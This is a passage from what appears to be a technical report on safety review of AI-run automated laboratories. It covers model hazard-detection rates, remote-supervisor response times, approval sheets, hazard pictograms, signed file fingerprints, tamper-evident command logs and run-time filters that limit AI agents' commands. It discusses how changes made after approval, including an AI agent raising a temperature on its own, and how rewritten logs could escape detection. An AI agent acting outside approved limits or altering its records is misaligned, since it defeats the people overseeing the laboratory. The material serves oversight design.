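| Person wearing a lab coat | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Person without a lab coat | 86.0% | 76.7% |
| Moving robots clear of an injured person | 19 of 20 trials | 8 of 20 trials |
| Moving robots clear of a fire | 18 of 20 trials | 18 of 20 trials |

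The published summary reports 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for decisions. An earlier version, *Chemist Eye* (2025), reported 97% for spotting hazards, and the drop is probably due to the harder pictures. The 95% reflects the best combinations of model and map. A laboratory using LLaVA-Phi3 would have done much worse after an injury.

LLaVA-Phi3 wrongly reported a collapse in 17% of the pictures of people who had not collapsed. At that rate, checking one person every minute for eight hours would produce about 82 false alarms, and staff would soon ignore them. Requiring several checks in a row to agree would help, though a model may repeat its mistake while the person stays in the same position.

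The good decisions about robots also depended heavily on ordinary software. In the trials in the table, it had already removed every position too close to a person or hazard, and the model chose from the rest. When LLaVA-7B had the full list of positions during a fire, it succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials. The failures included robots blocking each other, positions that did not exist, and robots parked too close to the fire. Newer models would probably do better, and GPT-4o mini succeeded in 38 of 40 trials with the shortened list, taking a little over two seconds each time. But it ran over the internet, so it would be unavailable if the connection failed.

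The fire alarm is simpler and faster. The infrared reading took about 0.3 seconds to reach the main computer, and the test alarm went off at 55 degrees, a threshold that would suit a plate meant to stay at 40 degrees. The researchers did not light a real fire, for safety reasons. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues acknowledge that a solvent fire could spread before the robots moved away. They do not trust the models to make safety decisions alone, and they present the system as an addition to smoke detectors and fire suppression.

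Mobile robots make a fire more dangerous because they carry lithium batteries. A battery that gets too hot can enter thermal runaway, in which its own reactions keep heating it until it burns or explodes. Ordinary fire alarms do not control the robots, so a robot could keep making deliveries during a fire and drive into it. The reviewer should ask where the robots park and charge, and what they do when the building alarm sounds. Fixed parking places away from solvents and exits are easier to check than a model's choice in an emergency. A robot should stay where it is if its only route passes the fire, unless it is blocking someone's escape.

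### What a remote supervisor can see and stop

At A-Lab in Berkeley, the robots halt when a rack jams, a sample spills or a material runs out. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that a sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. This works well for a jammed rack, which can wait until morning if the repair fails.

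It is a poor defence against anything fast. A camera can show that a vial is missing, but it may not show a clear liquid under the plate, and it cannot smell solvent. The student can stop any device that accepts commands over the network, but cannot close a bottle or wipe up a spill. Remote help is useful only if

t_detect + t_alert + t_respond + t_stop < t_harm

The left side is the total time needed to detect the fault, deliver the alert, have a person notice and assess it, and stop the machine. The right side is the time until the fault does serious harm.

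Suppose the heater in the electrolyte recipe gets stuck on, and the plate warms by 5 degrees a minute. Starting at 40 degrees, the plate sets off the alarm at 55 after 3 minutes and reaches 140, where the solvent's vapour can ignite, after 20. If the student needs 10 minutes to wake up and 5 more to log in and understand the problem, and the command takes a minute to work, the heater stops after 19 minutes, only a minute before the vapour can ignite. One missed message would use up that minute. An automatic cut-off at 55 degrees would act after 3 minutes, whether or not anyone woke up.

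In the Liverpool tests with staged hazards, the robot took about 128 seconds to cross the laboratory when the floor was clear and 461 seconds when there was a liquid spill. It presumably spent most of the extra five and a half minutes waiting for a person's permission. This suggests that people can take minutes to respond even in favourable conditions, since those involved were taking part in an experiment.

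The machines should therefore reach a safe state without help, and the remote supervisor should decide what happens next. Pressing "continue" on a phone is easy, so the laboratory should require an in-person inspection after a spill, a fire alarm or a stirrer failure. The alert also needs a second recipient in case the first does not answer. In a cloud laboratory, where the operator controls the building, the recipients should include someone on the operator's staff. A few unannounced test alarms at night would give the reviewer measured response times for the calculation.

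### Accidents in automated laboratories

Few accidents in automated laboratories have been made public, and there seems to be no well-documented case of an AI-planned run seriously injuring anyone. The hazards in the Liverpool studies were staged or simulated, and the events Sisson describes at A-Lab are stoppages.

This is weak evidence that the laboratories are safe. There are still few of them, most handle small quantities, and a laboratory may have no duty to publish a spill that hurt nobody. At Texas Tech, the earlier mistake with 30 grams of explosive never became known outside the research groups. Calculating an accident rate requires knowing both the number of incidents and the number of runs.

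Reviewers therefore have to learn from older accidents, such as the one at the German factory, and from their own laboratory's faults. Halts like A-Lab's are worth recording. For each one, the log should give the step, the sensor that detected the fault, the time until someone responded, and what would have happened if the sensor had failed. If a person noticed the fault before any sensor detected it, the laboratory should fix that gap in detection before it runs that step unattended again.

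## Writing summaries and choosing symbols for reviewers

Checking the plan, materials, code and shutdown procedures takes a lot of reading. A hardware file alone can be thousands of lines long, and few reviewers know both the chemistry and the code. Tobias and Wahab want developers to provide symbols and plain-language summaries, but they do not specify what a summary should contain or how to produce it. One such summary is an approval sheet, which the reviewer reads before approving a run. It should fit on one page and show which parts of the plan and code need a closer look.

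### What the sheet must show

| Entry | What the reviewer needs to see | Best source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The question, and the measurement that should answer it | The scientist who set the goal |
| Materials | Every substance, with its total for the run | Totals calculated from the code |
| Hazards | The dangers of each material, each pair and any likely by-product | Safety data sheets and the chemical review |
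| Highest temperature and pressure | The largest values, and the steps where they occur | A search of the code |
| Unusual steps | Anything new to the laboratory, hard to undo or missing from the plan | A comparison with the plan and earlier runs |
| Changes | Old and new values since the last approved run | A comparison of the two files |
| Shutdown | The safe state at each stage, and whom the system calls | The code and the results of the fault tests |
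| Not checked | Every check that nobody has made | The laboratory's list of checks |

Software can add up the materials and find the highest temperature setting, but people have to write the experiment's purpose and possible by-products on the sheet, because the code does not record them.

Blank entries are risky because a reviewer can misread them. Small vials rarely have a pressure sensor, so the pressure entry should read "not measured". An empty "not checked" entry could mean that people checked everything or that nobody filled it in. A fixed list of checks, each marked "yes" or "no", avoids this confusion.

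Comparing a run with the last approved one saves a lot of reading in a long campaign, but it can hide a gradual change. If the AI raises the temperature by 2 degrees in each of ten runs, every sheet shows a small change, yet the plate ends up 20 degrees hotter than at the start. The sheet should also show the values from the first approved run.

Settings such as stirring and capping need their own lines in the summary. Panapitiya and colleagues asked an engineer who knew the robot well to work with AutoLabs's agents and correct their mistakes. In one experiment, the engineer did not notice that the agents had left out the stirring speed. In another, the agents assigned caps and stirring speeds to the wrong plates, and the engineer missed this too. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that people easily overlook such details when they are concentrating on the chemicals.

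### Fixed rules or a language model

Software can write the summary using fixed rules that turn each command into a set sentence, or a language model can describe the code in its own words. The faulty electrolyte code, which treats a 1% stock of ethylene carbonate as the pure compound, is a good test of both methods. The sentences below illustrate what each method might produce for one vial.

| Method | Sentence on the sheet |
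| --- | --- |
| Copying from the plan | Vial A2 contains 0.2% ethylene carbonate. |
| Fixed rules applied to the code | Add 1 µL of 1% ethylene carbonate stock and 499 µL of propylene carbonate to vial A2. |
| A language model reading the code | Prepare a dilute ethylene carbonate sample in vial A2. |
| A calculation from the code and the bottle's label | Vial A2 contains 0.002% ethylene carbonate, but the plan requires 0.2%. |

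The sentence from the plan is the most misleading because it correctly describes what the scientist wanted, whether or not the code is right. A sheet drawn from the plan therefore cannot reveal an error in the code. The plan is a tempting source because it is already in ordinary language.

A language model can make the same mistake if it receives the plan and the code together, because it may describe the code as following the plan even where it doesn't. Giving the model only the code is safer. It should also be a different model from the one that wrote the code, since a model that once treated the stock as the pure compound may do so again. In *PUDA*, the agent that drafts a protocol can also explain it to the person who approves it. This is convenient, but the explanation may repeat the agent's mistakes.

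Fixed rules report the faulty volume accurately, but the reviewer still has to notice that 1 should be 100. The rules can also produce a long text. The electrolyte run has 64 additions, which would take 64 sentences if the rules described each one, or five if they grouped the additions by substance. An engineer can test the rules once and rely on them afterwards, as with AutoLabs's converter, whereas a language model may describe the same code differently the next day and leave out something important.

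It is sensible to use fixed rules to supply every material, amount and setting in a summary, and a calculation to compare the results with the plan. A language model can then shorten the text or explain an unusual step, but software should reject the model's version if it contains a number that the rules did not produce. Even an accurate summary may make a reviewer less likely to open the code, a form of automation bias.

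### Linking each sentence to the code

Each sentence on the sheet should carry the number of the step or line it describes, so the reviewer can open that part of the code. In the expert's 11-step electrolyte procedure, step 8 heats the plate to 40 degrees, step 9 waits 30 minutes, and step 10 returns the plate to 25 degrees. A sentence saying that the plate cools after half an hour should link to steps 9 and 10. If the code has no step 10, the software cannot make the link and should show the sentence as unsupported.

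The software should also list any line of code that no sentence describes, such as an extra rinse with water.

Some sentences in a summary depend on the whole file. "Nothing goes above 40 degrees" is true only if every heating command stays within that limit, including commands inside loops and any default values in the driver. This sentence should link to a list of all the heating commands. A link shows only where a sentence came from, and the sentence may still describe that line wrongly, so the reviewer should open at least the links for the highest temperature, the unusual steps and the changes.

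*LabCompiler* keeps a similar record for an earlier stage, in which its software looks for errors in a written protocol and repairs them before producing any code. For each repair, it records the problem, the evidence and the correction, so a reviewer can see where the final protocol differs from the one the scientist wrote. If the evidence does not resolve a scientific ambiguity, the software leaves the question for a person. Such questions belong on the approval sheet under "not checked" until someone answers them.

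### Tools that produce words and commands from one source

If the readable procedure and the executable code are separate files, somebody can change one and forget to update the other. Several protocol languages avoid this by producing both from a single description. King gives the example of LabOP, an open format for biological protocols that supports both readable procedures and automated runs. XDL, a similar language for chemistry, describes operations such as heating and adding reagents without tying them to a particular machine. According to *PRISM* (2026), such languages still give little help in checking whether a machine can physically carry out the steps, and writing in them requires specialist knowledge.

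King describes how an experimental design becomes a formal protocol, then a schedule, and then commands for each device. Even with a single source, a summary produced from the protocol cannot show a mistake made later, in the schedule or the device commands. The best source for the reviewer's sheet is therefore the last version that software can still turn into readable sentences.

However, the last version can be much longer. In one example from *LabCompiler*, the instruction to add 100 microlitres of blue dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers. The sheet could show the short instruction with the number of wells, and let the reviewer open the full list of transfers.

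Other tools show the workflow on a screen. *IvoryOS* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web interface that builds a form for each command in a laboratory's Python code. The form shows the command's name, inputs and any default values. Users arrange the commands into a workflow, which the software converts into Python. Zhang and colleagues connected IvoryOS to six autonomous laboratories at two organisations, and report that installing it and connecting it to a laboratory for the first time takes 10 to 30 minutes.

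A reviewer who uses IvoryOS depends on the names programmers chose. A form can show that `time` must be a number without showing whether it is in seconds or minutes. A block on the screen may open a valve or run a complete experiment that somebody built earlier, so the reviewer needs to be able to see what is inside it. In an optimisation campaign, a block may also contain placeholders whose values the software will choose later, and the sheet should give the permitted range for each. Zhang and colleagues state that IvoryOS itself adds no safety checks, and they leave it to developers to offer users only safe tasks.

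*NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) uses a language model to plan the workflow and fixed rules to display it as coloured blocks. The user can inspect and edit the blocks before starting the run, and the software then executes the displayed workflow without calling the language model again. This is a good design for approval because the reviewer sees what will run. The software can also require approval for each command that the AI sends directly, but this would be tedious in a long experiment. One example workflow, which mixes dyes to match a colour, contains 157 device commands in 12 rounds, but a reviewer can read it as about 20 blocks. Yoshikawa and Tamura acknowledge that blocks become cumbersome as workflows grow longer and more complex.

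Some laboratory systems have neither a visual editor nor support for instructions in ordinary language. According to *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), scientists have to use Python to write any protocol for AlabOS and multi-step protocols for ChemOS 2.0. A chemist who does not read Python would need a separate summary or an engineer's help to review these protocols.

There is little evidence on whether such interfaces help reviewers. Yoshikawa and Tamura tested theirs on 21 school students at a science museum in Tokyo, who answered a standard ten-question usability survey after a 20-minute session. The average score was 71.8 out of 100, slightly above the usual average of 68, but with so few students the difference could easily be due to chance. Some students also felt that they would need technical support and would have to learn a lot first. The survey did not test whether anyone could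 find an error in a workflow. IvoryOS worked with six laboratories, but that did not test reviewing either. A more useful study would give chemists and engineers faulty workflows, with and without an approval sheet, and count the errors they found.

### How well people understand hazard pictograms

The Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a United Nations scheme for classifying chemicals, uses pictograms such as a flame or a skull and crossbones inside a red diamond. Some pictograms represent a single hazard and others cover several, according to Washington State University. The flame over a circle always means an oxidiser. The health hazard symbol, however, can mean that a substance causes cancer, harms reproduction or damages particular organs, according to San Francisco State University. A reviewer who sees only that symbol does not know which precautions to look for.

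Many people who work around chemicals misread hazard pictograms. *Comparison of Health Complaints, Occupational Risks, and Occupational Health Practices* reports answers from 608 hospital workers, and *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* from 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran.

| Hazard shown | Correct answers, 608 hospital workers | Correct answers, 68 hospital cleaners |
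| --- | --- | --- |
| Flammable | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Toxic | About half | 77.9% |
| Oxidiser | 17.3% | 51.5% |
| Gas under pressure | 14.8% | 38.2% |
| Irritant | 7.9% | 25.0% |

The poor result for oxidisers matters for the electrolyte run, which uses lithium perchlorate, an oxidiser. The oxidiser symbol contains a flame, as the flammable symbol does, so people may take it to mean "flammable". They would then keep the material away from sparks but might store it next to a solvent.

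Understanding of hazard symbols varies widely between places. In Tehran, 16 of 18 cleaners at one hospital recognised the oxidiser symbol, compared with 2 of 15 at another. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a South African study in which only three of 12 warning symbols were understood by more than half the workers: the skull and crossbones (81%), the flammable symbol (61%) and the explosive symbol (54%). In Malaysia, 150 industrial workers understood almost all the GHS pictograms well enough to meet an international standard.

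Such conclusions depend on the standard used. Only two of the 11 signs in the Tehran study met the American standard of 85% correct answers, but at least six would have met the international threshold of about 67%. Even that lower threshold allows one reader in three to misunderstand a symbol, which is too many for an approval sheet that only one or two people will read.

Training appears to help. Among the 608 hospital workers, knowledge did not differ between professions but differed significantly between people with and without safety training. *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols* tested the symbols on malaria test kits in four international settings. Participants from Cuba, who had recently taken part in biosafety training, did best on the biological risk symbol. In *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers*, nursing students in Poland identified medication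 pictograms correctly in 78.3% of answers at first and 99.5% in a later recall test. These results do not show how much a course on hazard pictograms would improve a reviewer's score, because people with safety training may differ from others in other ways and medication pictograms are a different set of symbols.

Most of these people were not scientists. A chemist would probably do much better, but an automation engineer or a molecular biologist might not. Printing the meaning beside every symbol, such as "oxidiser" next to the flame over circle, is a simple precaution. The symbol then draws attention to the hazard, and the reader does not have to remember what it means. *Comprehension of hazard communication* (2013) compared safety data sheets and labels with and without pictograms, and concluded that adding pictograms may benefit users.

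A reader who knows every pictogram can still miss a hazard, because the symbols describe products as sold. Propylene carbonate can burn, but its vapour ignites only at temperatures above the GHS limit for flammable liquids, so its bottle carries no flame symbol. A reviewer who looked for a flame symbol next to an oxidiser symbol would not notice that the electrolyte run combines an oxidiser with a fuel. No bottle carries a symbol for hydrogen fluoride either, because it is a by-product. The pictograms on the sheet should cover mixtures and likely by-products as well as the supplied materials.

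The same pictogram can also represent different degrees of danger. The two suppliers that disagree about how strongly lithium perchlorate oxidises would both use the flame-over-circle pictogram. The sheet should include the hazard category if it affects the precautions.

### Genetic symbols, deck maps and timelines

Biologists can draw genetic designs with a standard set of symbols called SBOL Visual. A bent arrow represents a promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. A wide arrow represents a sequence that codes for a protein, and a T shape marks where reading stops. A reviewer can see the parts of a plasmid and their order far more quickly from a row of these symbols than from thousands of letters of DNA sequence.

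Such a diagram would not reveal all the problems in the fluorescent protein plasmid discussed earlier. The single changed base that turns the protein blue would not change any symbol. The 612 unexplained bases would appear only if the software drew DNA it did not recognise. The sheet should therefore show the length of any unknown section and the number of differences from the approved sequence.

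A deck map shows where each bottle and plate should be on the robot's deck, according to the code. *Accelerating drug discovery with Artificial* (2025) describes laboratory software with a more elaborate version, a three-dimensional model that mirrors the laboratory and its equipment. A map drawn from the code cannot show that somebody has put the wrong bottle on the deck, but a photograph beside it, taken just before the run, lets the reviewer compare the two.

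A plate map shows what each vial will receive. In the expert's layout for the electrolytes, the four rows hold different salts or amounts of salt, and the six columns receive 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 microlitres of the ethylene carbonate stock. The faulty code would add 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 microlitres instead. If the map used darker colours for larger volumes and always gave the largest volume the darkest colour, the correct and faulty maps would look identical. The map should print the volumes, or use a colour scale based on the approved plan.

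A timeline with one bar for each device is better for showing what happens at the same time. A heater that the code never turns off appears as a bar with no end. The bar for open vials shows how long the hexafluorophosphate could be exposed to moist air. The timeline should use durations from a dry run where possible. In the electrolyte procedure, the 30-minute wait comes immediately after the command to heat. If the robot starts counting before the plate is warm, the vials spend less than 30 minutes at 40 degrees, and a timeline based only on the commands would not show this.

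### A specimen sheet for the electrolyte run

The sheet below is for a third run of the recipe, after a reviewer has approved two earlier ones. The step numbers refer to the expert's 11 steps, and the symbols are in square brackets.

| Entry | Electrolyte run 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Make 24 electrolytes to compare three lithium salts, with 0 to 1% ethylene carbonate. |
| Materials | Lithium perchlorate 120 mg, lithium tetrafluoroborate 120 mg, lithium hexafluorophosphate 420 mg, 1% ethylene carbonate stock 6 mL, propylene carbonate 6 mL (steps 1–5). |
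| Hazards | [Flame over circle: oxidiser] Perchlorate could feed a solvent fire. [Skull and crossbones: toxic] [Corrosion: burns] Hexafluorophosphate and water could release 277 mg of hydrogen fluoride. |
| Highest values | 40 °C for 30 minutes (steps 8–9). Pressure not measured. |
| Unusual steps | Hexafluorophosphate stands in open vials under dry gas for at least 12 minutes (steps 3–6). |
| Changes since run 2 | New bottle of propylene carbonate, 13 ppm water. |
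| Shutdown | Heater off, caps on, exhaust on, door shut. Call the hydrogen fluoride responder. |
| Not checked | Identity of the salts in their bottles. Response to losing the dry gas. |

The sheet is short enough to read in a minute or two, but it leaves out several things that a reviewer might need:

- The shutdown entry gives the safe state for the heating stage only.
- The hydrogen fluoride figure does not include what the tetrafluoroborate could add.
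- The materials entry gives the amounts the run uses, not the larger amounts in the bottles on the deck.
- The sheet does not give the stirring speed, which is 700 revolutions per minute, the fastest that AutoLabs permits.
- There is nothing about where the waste goes or what is already in the waste bottles.

The temperature entry has a more serious weakness. If the software took "30 minutes" from the wait in step 9, the sheet would look the same without step 10 in the code. The software should calculate the heating time from the commands that start and end the heating, and print "no end" if it cannot find the end command.

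A reviewer could spot the dilution error in the materials entry only if they knew the correct totals. Printing the plan's totals beside the code's would make the error obvious.

Adding every missing detail would make the sheet too long to read quickly. A plate map, a timeline, the waste plan and the safe states for the other steps could go on the back. For this recipe, the reviewer should also read all 11 steps, which takes only a few minutes.

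## Keeping the run to what was approved

The machines can carry out a different run from the one the reviewer approved, even if nobody intends it, because people and AI agents can make changes after approval without updating the approval sheet. For example, a scientist might correct a volume in the script an hour before launch, a technician might replace an empty bottle with a similar product from another supplier, or an AI agent might raise the temperature because the reaction looks slow.

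Driver updates are easy to miss because the script stays the same. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes laboratory software that can replace a driver without restarting its host program, after checking that the new driver's commands have the expected form. This saves time, but the new driver could turn the same "set temperature" command into a different signal halfway through a campaign. *PUDA*'s rule against rewriting drivers during a run is safer.

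Tobias and Wahab want it to be impossible to change the plan or the code after approval. A laboratory can come close to this by storing the approved files where the AI cannot change them, having the reviewer sign a digital fingerprint of the files, checking at launch that the files still match it, and logging every command.

### Storing, fingerprinting and signing the files

The approved files belong in a folder that the AI and the scientist's everyday account can read but not change. They should include the plan, the script, the driver versions, the concentration in each bottle and the limits. In the oxidant test by Liu and colleagues, the injection limit went from 20 to 30 without approval because the campaign's limits were in a record that could still be edited.

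An administrator can still change a locked folder, and permissions can be set incorrectly, so the laboratory also needs a way to notice changes. A hash function turns a file into a short string, called a fingerprint, that changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces fingerprints of 64 characters. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), a study of software for microfluidics laboratories, lists the fingerprints of its locked protocols, one of which begins 1402752425f1. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that anyone can recompute a fingerprint later, and that a match is evidence that the file's bytes have not changed.

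A fingerprint does not show who approved the file, and a person who can replace the file may be able to replace the stored fingerprint too. A digital signature deals with both problems because the reviewer's secret key turns the fingerprint into a code that others can check but cannot produce. The key should be kept on something the AI cannot use, such as a security card. The signature should also cover the machine, the campaign and an expiry date, or somebody could reuse an old approval.

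At launch, a separate program recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature and does not start the run if either is wrong. It must then run the copy it checked, because someone could change the file between the check and the start. *Qubit-to-Motion* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a simulated robot that packs objects into bins. The software validates the planned route, records its fingerprint and seals it before the robot moves. *PUDA* has a command that fingerprints a project's protocols, runs and measurements, but describes it as a way to trace an experiment's history, so a laboratory would have to add the check at launch.

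### One changed volume

SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, but a toy fingerprint shows the principle. For each number in a file, in order, it multiplies the previous result by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The table shows this calculation for one vial of the electrolyte recipe, before and after somebody changes the volume of stock from 100 to 110 microlitres.

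| Number in the file | Approved | Result | Edited | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock, µL | 100 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Solvent, µL | 400 | 509 | 400 | 819 |
| Temperature, °C | 40 | 864 | 40 | 504 |
| Heating time, minutes | 30 | 892 | 30 | 699 |

The reviewer signed the version with fingerprint 892, but the launch program computes 699, so it blocks the run. It would also block a run after somebody corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, because a fingerprint does not show whether a change matters. Software can list the differences between the two versions, and if the differences are trivial, the reviewer can sign the new version within minutes. Without a quick way to re-approve a run, people will be tempted to switch off the check.

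The toy fingerprint would be useless against a deliberate change because it has only 997 possible values. For example, a vial with 101 µL of stock and 369 µL of solvent also gives 892. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values and was designed so that finding two files with the same value is impractical.

### What a fingerprint cannot cover

A fingerprint of a file that lists "1% stock" cannot confirm what is in the bottle, or reveal a worn pump, a badly calibrated thermometer or a blocked exhaust. If an agent chooses commands during the run, the approved file contains only the agent's goal and limits, so the fingerprint does not cover the commands. The vendor may also update the AI model behind the agent, so the file should name the exact model version.

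In the flow-chemistry campaign that Müller and colleagues describe in *La Agente Óptima*, the robot would not start until a technician had certified the vials. The technician logged in at the robot's own computer with a name and PIN, edited a table of vials until it matched those in the machine, and confirmed it. The AI could not submit the form over the network. Each request also carried a single-use code, so nobody could reuse an old confirmation.

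This procedure requires a named person to look at the deck, but the form is pre-filled with the requested layout, so it is easy to agree without looking closely. The deck can also change after it is certified. A technician completed the setup on 23 July 2026, and the campaign's first session began the next day, so somebody could have swapped a bottle in between. Scanning the barcodes and photographing the deck just before launch would reduce that risk.

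### Logging every command

A log shows whether the commands that reached the machines were the approved ones. *PUDA* records each command with its run, step, machine, inputs and time. Müller and colleagues' system also records who acted and the fingerprint of the robot's state before and after. Actions the software takes by itself, such as a restart, appear under a separate "system" identity, which distinguishes them from a technician's decisions.

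Each entry in that log also contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody edits entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51, and the software can report where the chain breaks. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of software agents, points out two weaknesses of such chains. No later entry protects the last one, and a person who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every link. The remedy is to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a place outside that person's control, such as the safety office's server.

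Deleted entries are easier to spot if the log is numbered. In *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026), the software signs records in numbered batches, so an altered record fails the signature check and a missing one leaves a gap. This adds 136 bytes to a batch of 256 records, so storage is not a reason to omit it. The laboratory still has to check the log. After each run, software can list every command that isn't in the approved script and send the list to the reviewer.

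### Changes that need fresh approval

A laboratory should decide in advance which changes to an approved experiment have to go back to the reviewer. If every change needed a new review, an agent could not adjust anything on its own.

| Part of the run | Needs fresh approval | Needs only a log entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materials | A new substance, organism or concentration | A new bottle of the same product that has passed the usual checks |
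| Conditions | A value outside the approved range, or a wider range | A value inside the range, or a narrower range |
| Code | Any edit to the script, a driver or a safety limit | A choice between routes the reviewer has already approved |
| Equipment | A different vessel, machine or room | An identical spare that has passed the same tests |
| AI | A new model or a new goal | A new suggestion from the same model |
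| Recovery | Repeating a step that adds material | Repeating a measurement, up to an approved number of times |
| Scale | More runs or a larger total amount | Stopping early |

Müller and colleagues' agent produced a similar list. The operator asked whether the agent could continue after the first 20 experiments without its specialist, a second AI agent that writes the campaign code. The agent replied that it could run ten more experiments alone, but would need the specialist for a wider search space, a new objective, a changed analytical method, a different reactor or edits to the code. This is a reasonable division of labour between two AI agents, but neither is a human reviewer. Ten more experiments would also produce more waste, so they would need fresh approval if they exceeded the approved total.

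Changing how the software chooses experiments can matter even if no machine limit changes. In another campaign by the same team, an agent searched for a mixture of ethanol, soap and water that would spread on a surface at a particular angle. Its program recorded failed measurements as 180 degrees, the worst possible result, which steered later experiments away from promising mixtures. The agent proposed retrying a failed measurement up to twice before dropping it, and lowering the maximum ethanol content from 60% to 50%. The operator approved the repair. According to the table, the lower maximum needed only a log entry, but the new code needed approval because it affected which mixtures the machine would make.

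Automatic recovery needs a limit as well. The software that controls Müller and colleagues' flow-chemistry robot restarts a campaign after most faults, but a person must intervene if the same fault occurs twice in a row. The software cannot clear this count by restarting the server.

The fluorescent protein experiment shows how the table applies to an agent that adjusts conditions during a run. Suppose the reviewer has approved one strain of bacteria, one plasmid, temperatures from 25 to 37 degrees, shaking at up to 300 revolutions per minute, and two repeats of any reading. The bacteria glow weakly at 30 degrees, so the agent raises the temperature to 34. The software logs the change and allows it. When a reading fails, the agent repeats it once, which is also allowed.

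The agent then requests 40 degrees. The software keeps the plate at 34 degrees and sends the request to the reviewer. A request to shake at 500 revolutions per minute also goes to the reviewer. If the agent proposes another strain, the biosafety committee may have to approve it too. The software makes these decisions by comparing each request with the approved values, and it should not rely on the agent to judge whether a change is important.

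### Safe-SDL's run-time filter

Run-time checks of this kind have worked on a real instrument. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the agent called its software tools 465 times, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent. The others were mostly duplicate requests and conflicts over the instrument. No request used an unapproved method or exceeded the injection limit, so the campaign did not test whether the software would stop one that did. Nobody used the emergency stop either.

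Those checks accept a command or refuse it. *Safe-SDL* proposes a filter that can also alter a command, by as little as safety requires. The filter solves this problem many times during a run:

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖²

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_AI is the command the AI proposes and u* is the command the machine receives. The laboratory's state is x, and h(x) is the safety margin, which is positive inside the limit and zero at it. The first term of the condition is how fast the margin would change without any command, and the second is the command's effect on that rate. The third, α(h(x)), is the fastest the margin may shrink, and it falls to zero at the limit.

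A heater makes a simple example, with illustrative numbers. The liquid must stay at or below 60 degrees, so h is 60 − T. The room is at 20 degrees. The liquid loses 0.05 degrees a minute for every degree it is above the room, and each percent of heater power adds 0.1 degrees a minute. If α(h) is 0.2h, the condition becomes

0.05(T − 20) − 0.1u + 0.2(60 − T) ≥ 0

| Liquid temperature | Power the AI wants | Power the heater gets |
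| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 °C | 80% | 65% |
| 50 °C | 80% | 35% |
| 60 °C | 80% | 20% |

At 60 degrees, 20% power only replaces the heat the liquid loses, so the temperature stops rising. If the AI had asked for 30% at 50 degrees, the filter would not have changed the command.

The guarantee depends on the model of the heater. If a reaction in the liquid adds 1.5 degrees a minute that the model leaves out, and the AI keeps commanding 80%, the liquid settles at 67.5 degrees instead of 60. The filter's model should therefore include the worst heat release from the chemical review, and the reviewer should sign the model and its limits along with the code. The method suits quantities that a machine can adjust continuously, such as heater power or pump speed, but not one-off additions. The log should record both the AI's command and the altered one, because frequent interventions by the filter may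 mean that the plan is poor.

### The sequence before each command

*Safe-SDL* also proposes a sequence of steps for each physical operation:

1. Create: the AI submits the change it wants, and the software logs the request and the reasons for it.
2. Read: the software reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. Simulate: a model of the laboratory predicts the whole course of the operation, including any brief spike along the way.
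4. Test: the software compares the prediction with the approved limits.
5. Execute: the machines act, and the software stops them if the readings depart too far from the prediction.

The software then confirms the result and releases the equipment. Reserving the equipment prevents two AI agents from sending it conflicting commands. If a step fails, the software cancels the operation and restores the earlier state where it can, though changes to a database are easier to reverse than changes to the contents of a flask.

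*Safe-SDL* abbreviates its sequence as CRUTD and cites UniLabOS as a working example of its principles. In *UniLabOS*, however, the same letters stand for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations for tracking materials. The transfer operation does share a useful idea with *Safe-SDL*, since the software records a material's move only after the device confirms it.

UniLabOS has run on real equipment in four demonstrations, including a battery electrolyte facility and a synthesis that made 5.3 grams of product. When the researchers disconnected the computer that controlled battery assembly, the scheduler paused the tasks that depended on it while another station kept working. None of the demonstrations tested the filter or the full sequence in *Safe-SDL*. *Safe-SDL* presents its overheating catalyst example as a documented intervention, but *UniLabOS* does not describe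 that event, and *Safe-SDL* leaves deployment results to a later version.

In the UniLabOS design, a local computer can keep carrying out queued tasks after it loses its connection to the cloud. If a reviewer withdraws approval during an outage, the queued tasks may still run. The local computer should therefore store an expiry time for each approval and start no new tasks after that time.

### The October 2026 audit framework

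*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which shares several authors with *Safe-SDL*, presents a design for recording what an autonomous laboratory does and why. The design divides the history of each action into six types of event. The examples below are for heating the electrolytes.

| Event | What the record would show |
| --- | --- |
| Proposal | The AI asks for 40 degrees |
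| Gate | The software checks the limits and allows the command |
| Dispatch | The software sends it to the heater |
| Acknowledge | The heater accepts it into its queue |
| Complete | The plate has reached 40 degrees and stayed there |
| Compensate | After a fault, the software brings the plate to a safe temperature |

Each event's entry lists the events that led to it, so an investigator could tell whether the AI requested the wrong temperature, the software wrongly allowed it, or the heater failed to carry out a correct command. The separate entries for "acknowledge" and "complete" matter because a device can accept a command and never finish it.

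The record must also include the sensor readings with their units and age, the exact command, the device's reply, the reason for each safety decision, any human override, and the versions of the software and settings. Devices would have to declare which operations are irreversible, so that the software can require a higher level of approval for them or block automatic retries.

Zhang and colleagues have built the control software, the connections to devices and a database of commands and replies. They have proposed but not yet built the linked event record and the safety gate, and they have not yet tested replay, safety or transfer between devices. In normal use, the existing database only adds entries, but someone with privileged access could alter them. Linking the entries by fingerprint, as Müller and colleagues do, would make alterations easier to detect. The database also records when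 the computer received a message, which may differ from when the device acted.

### What 21 CFR Part 11 already requires

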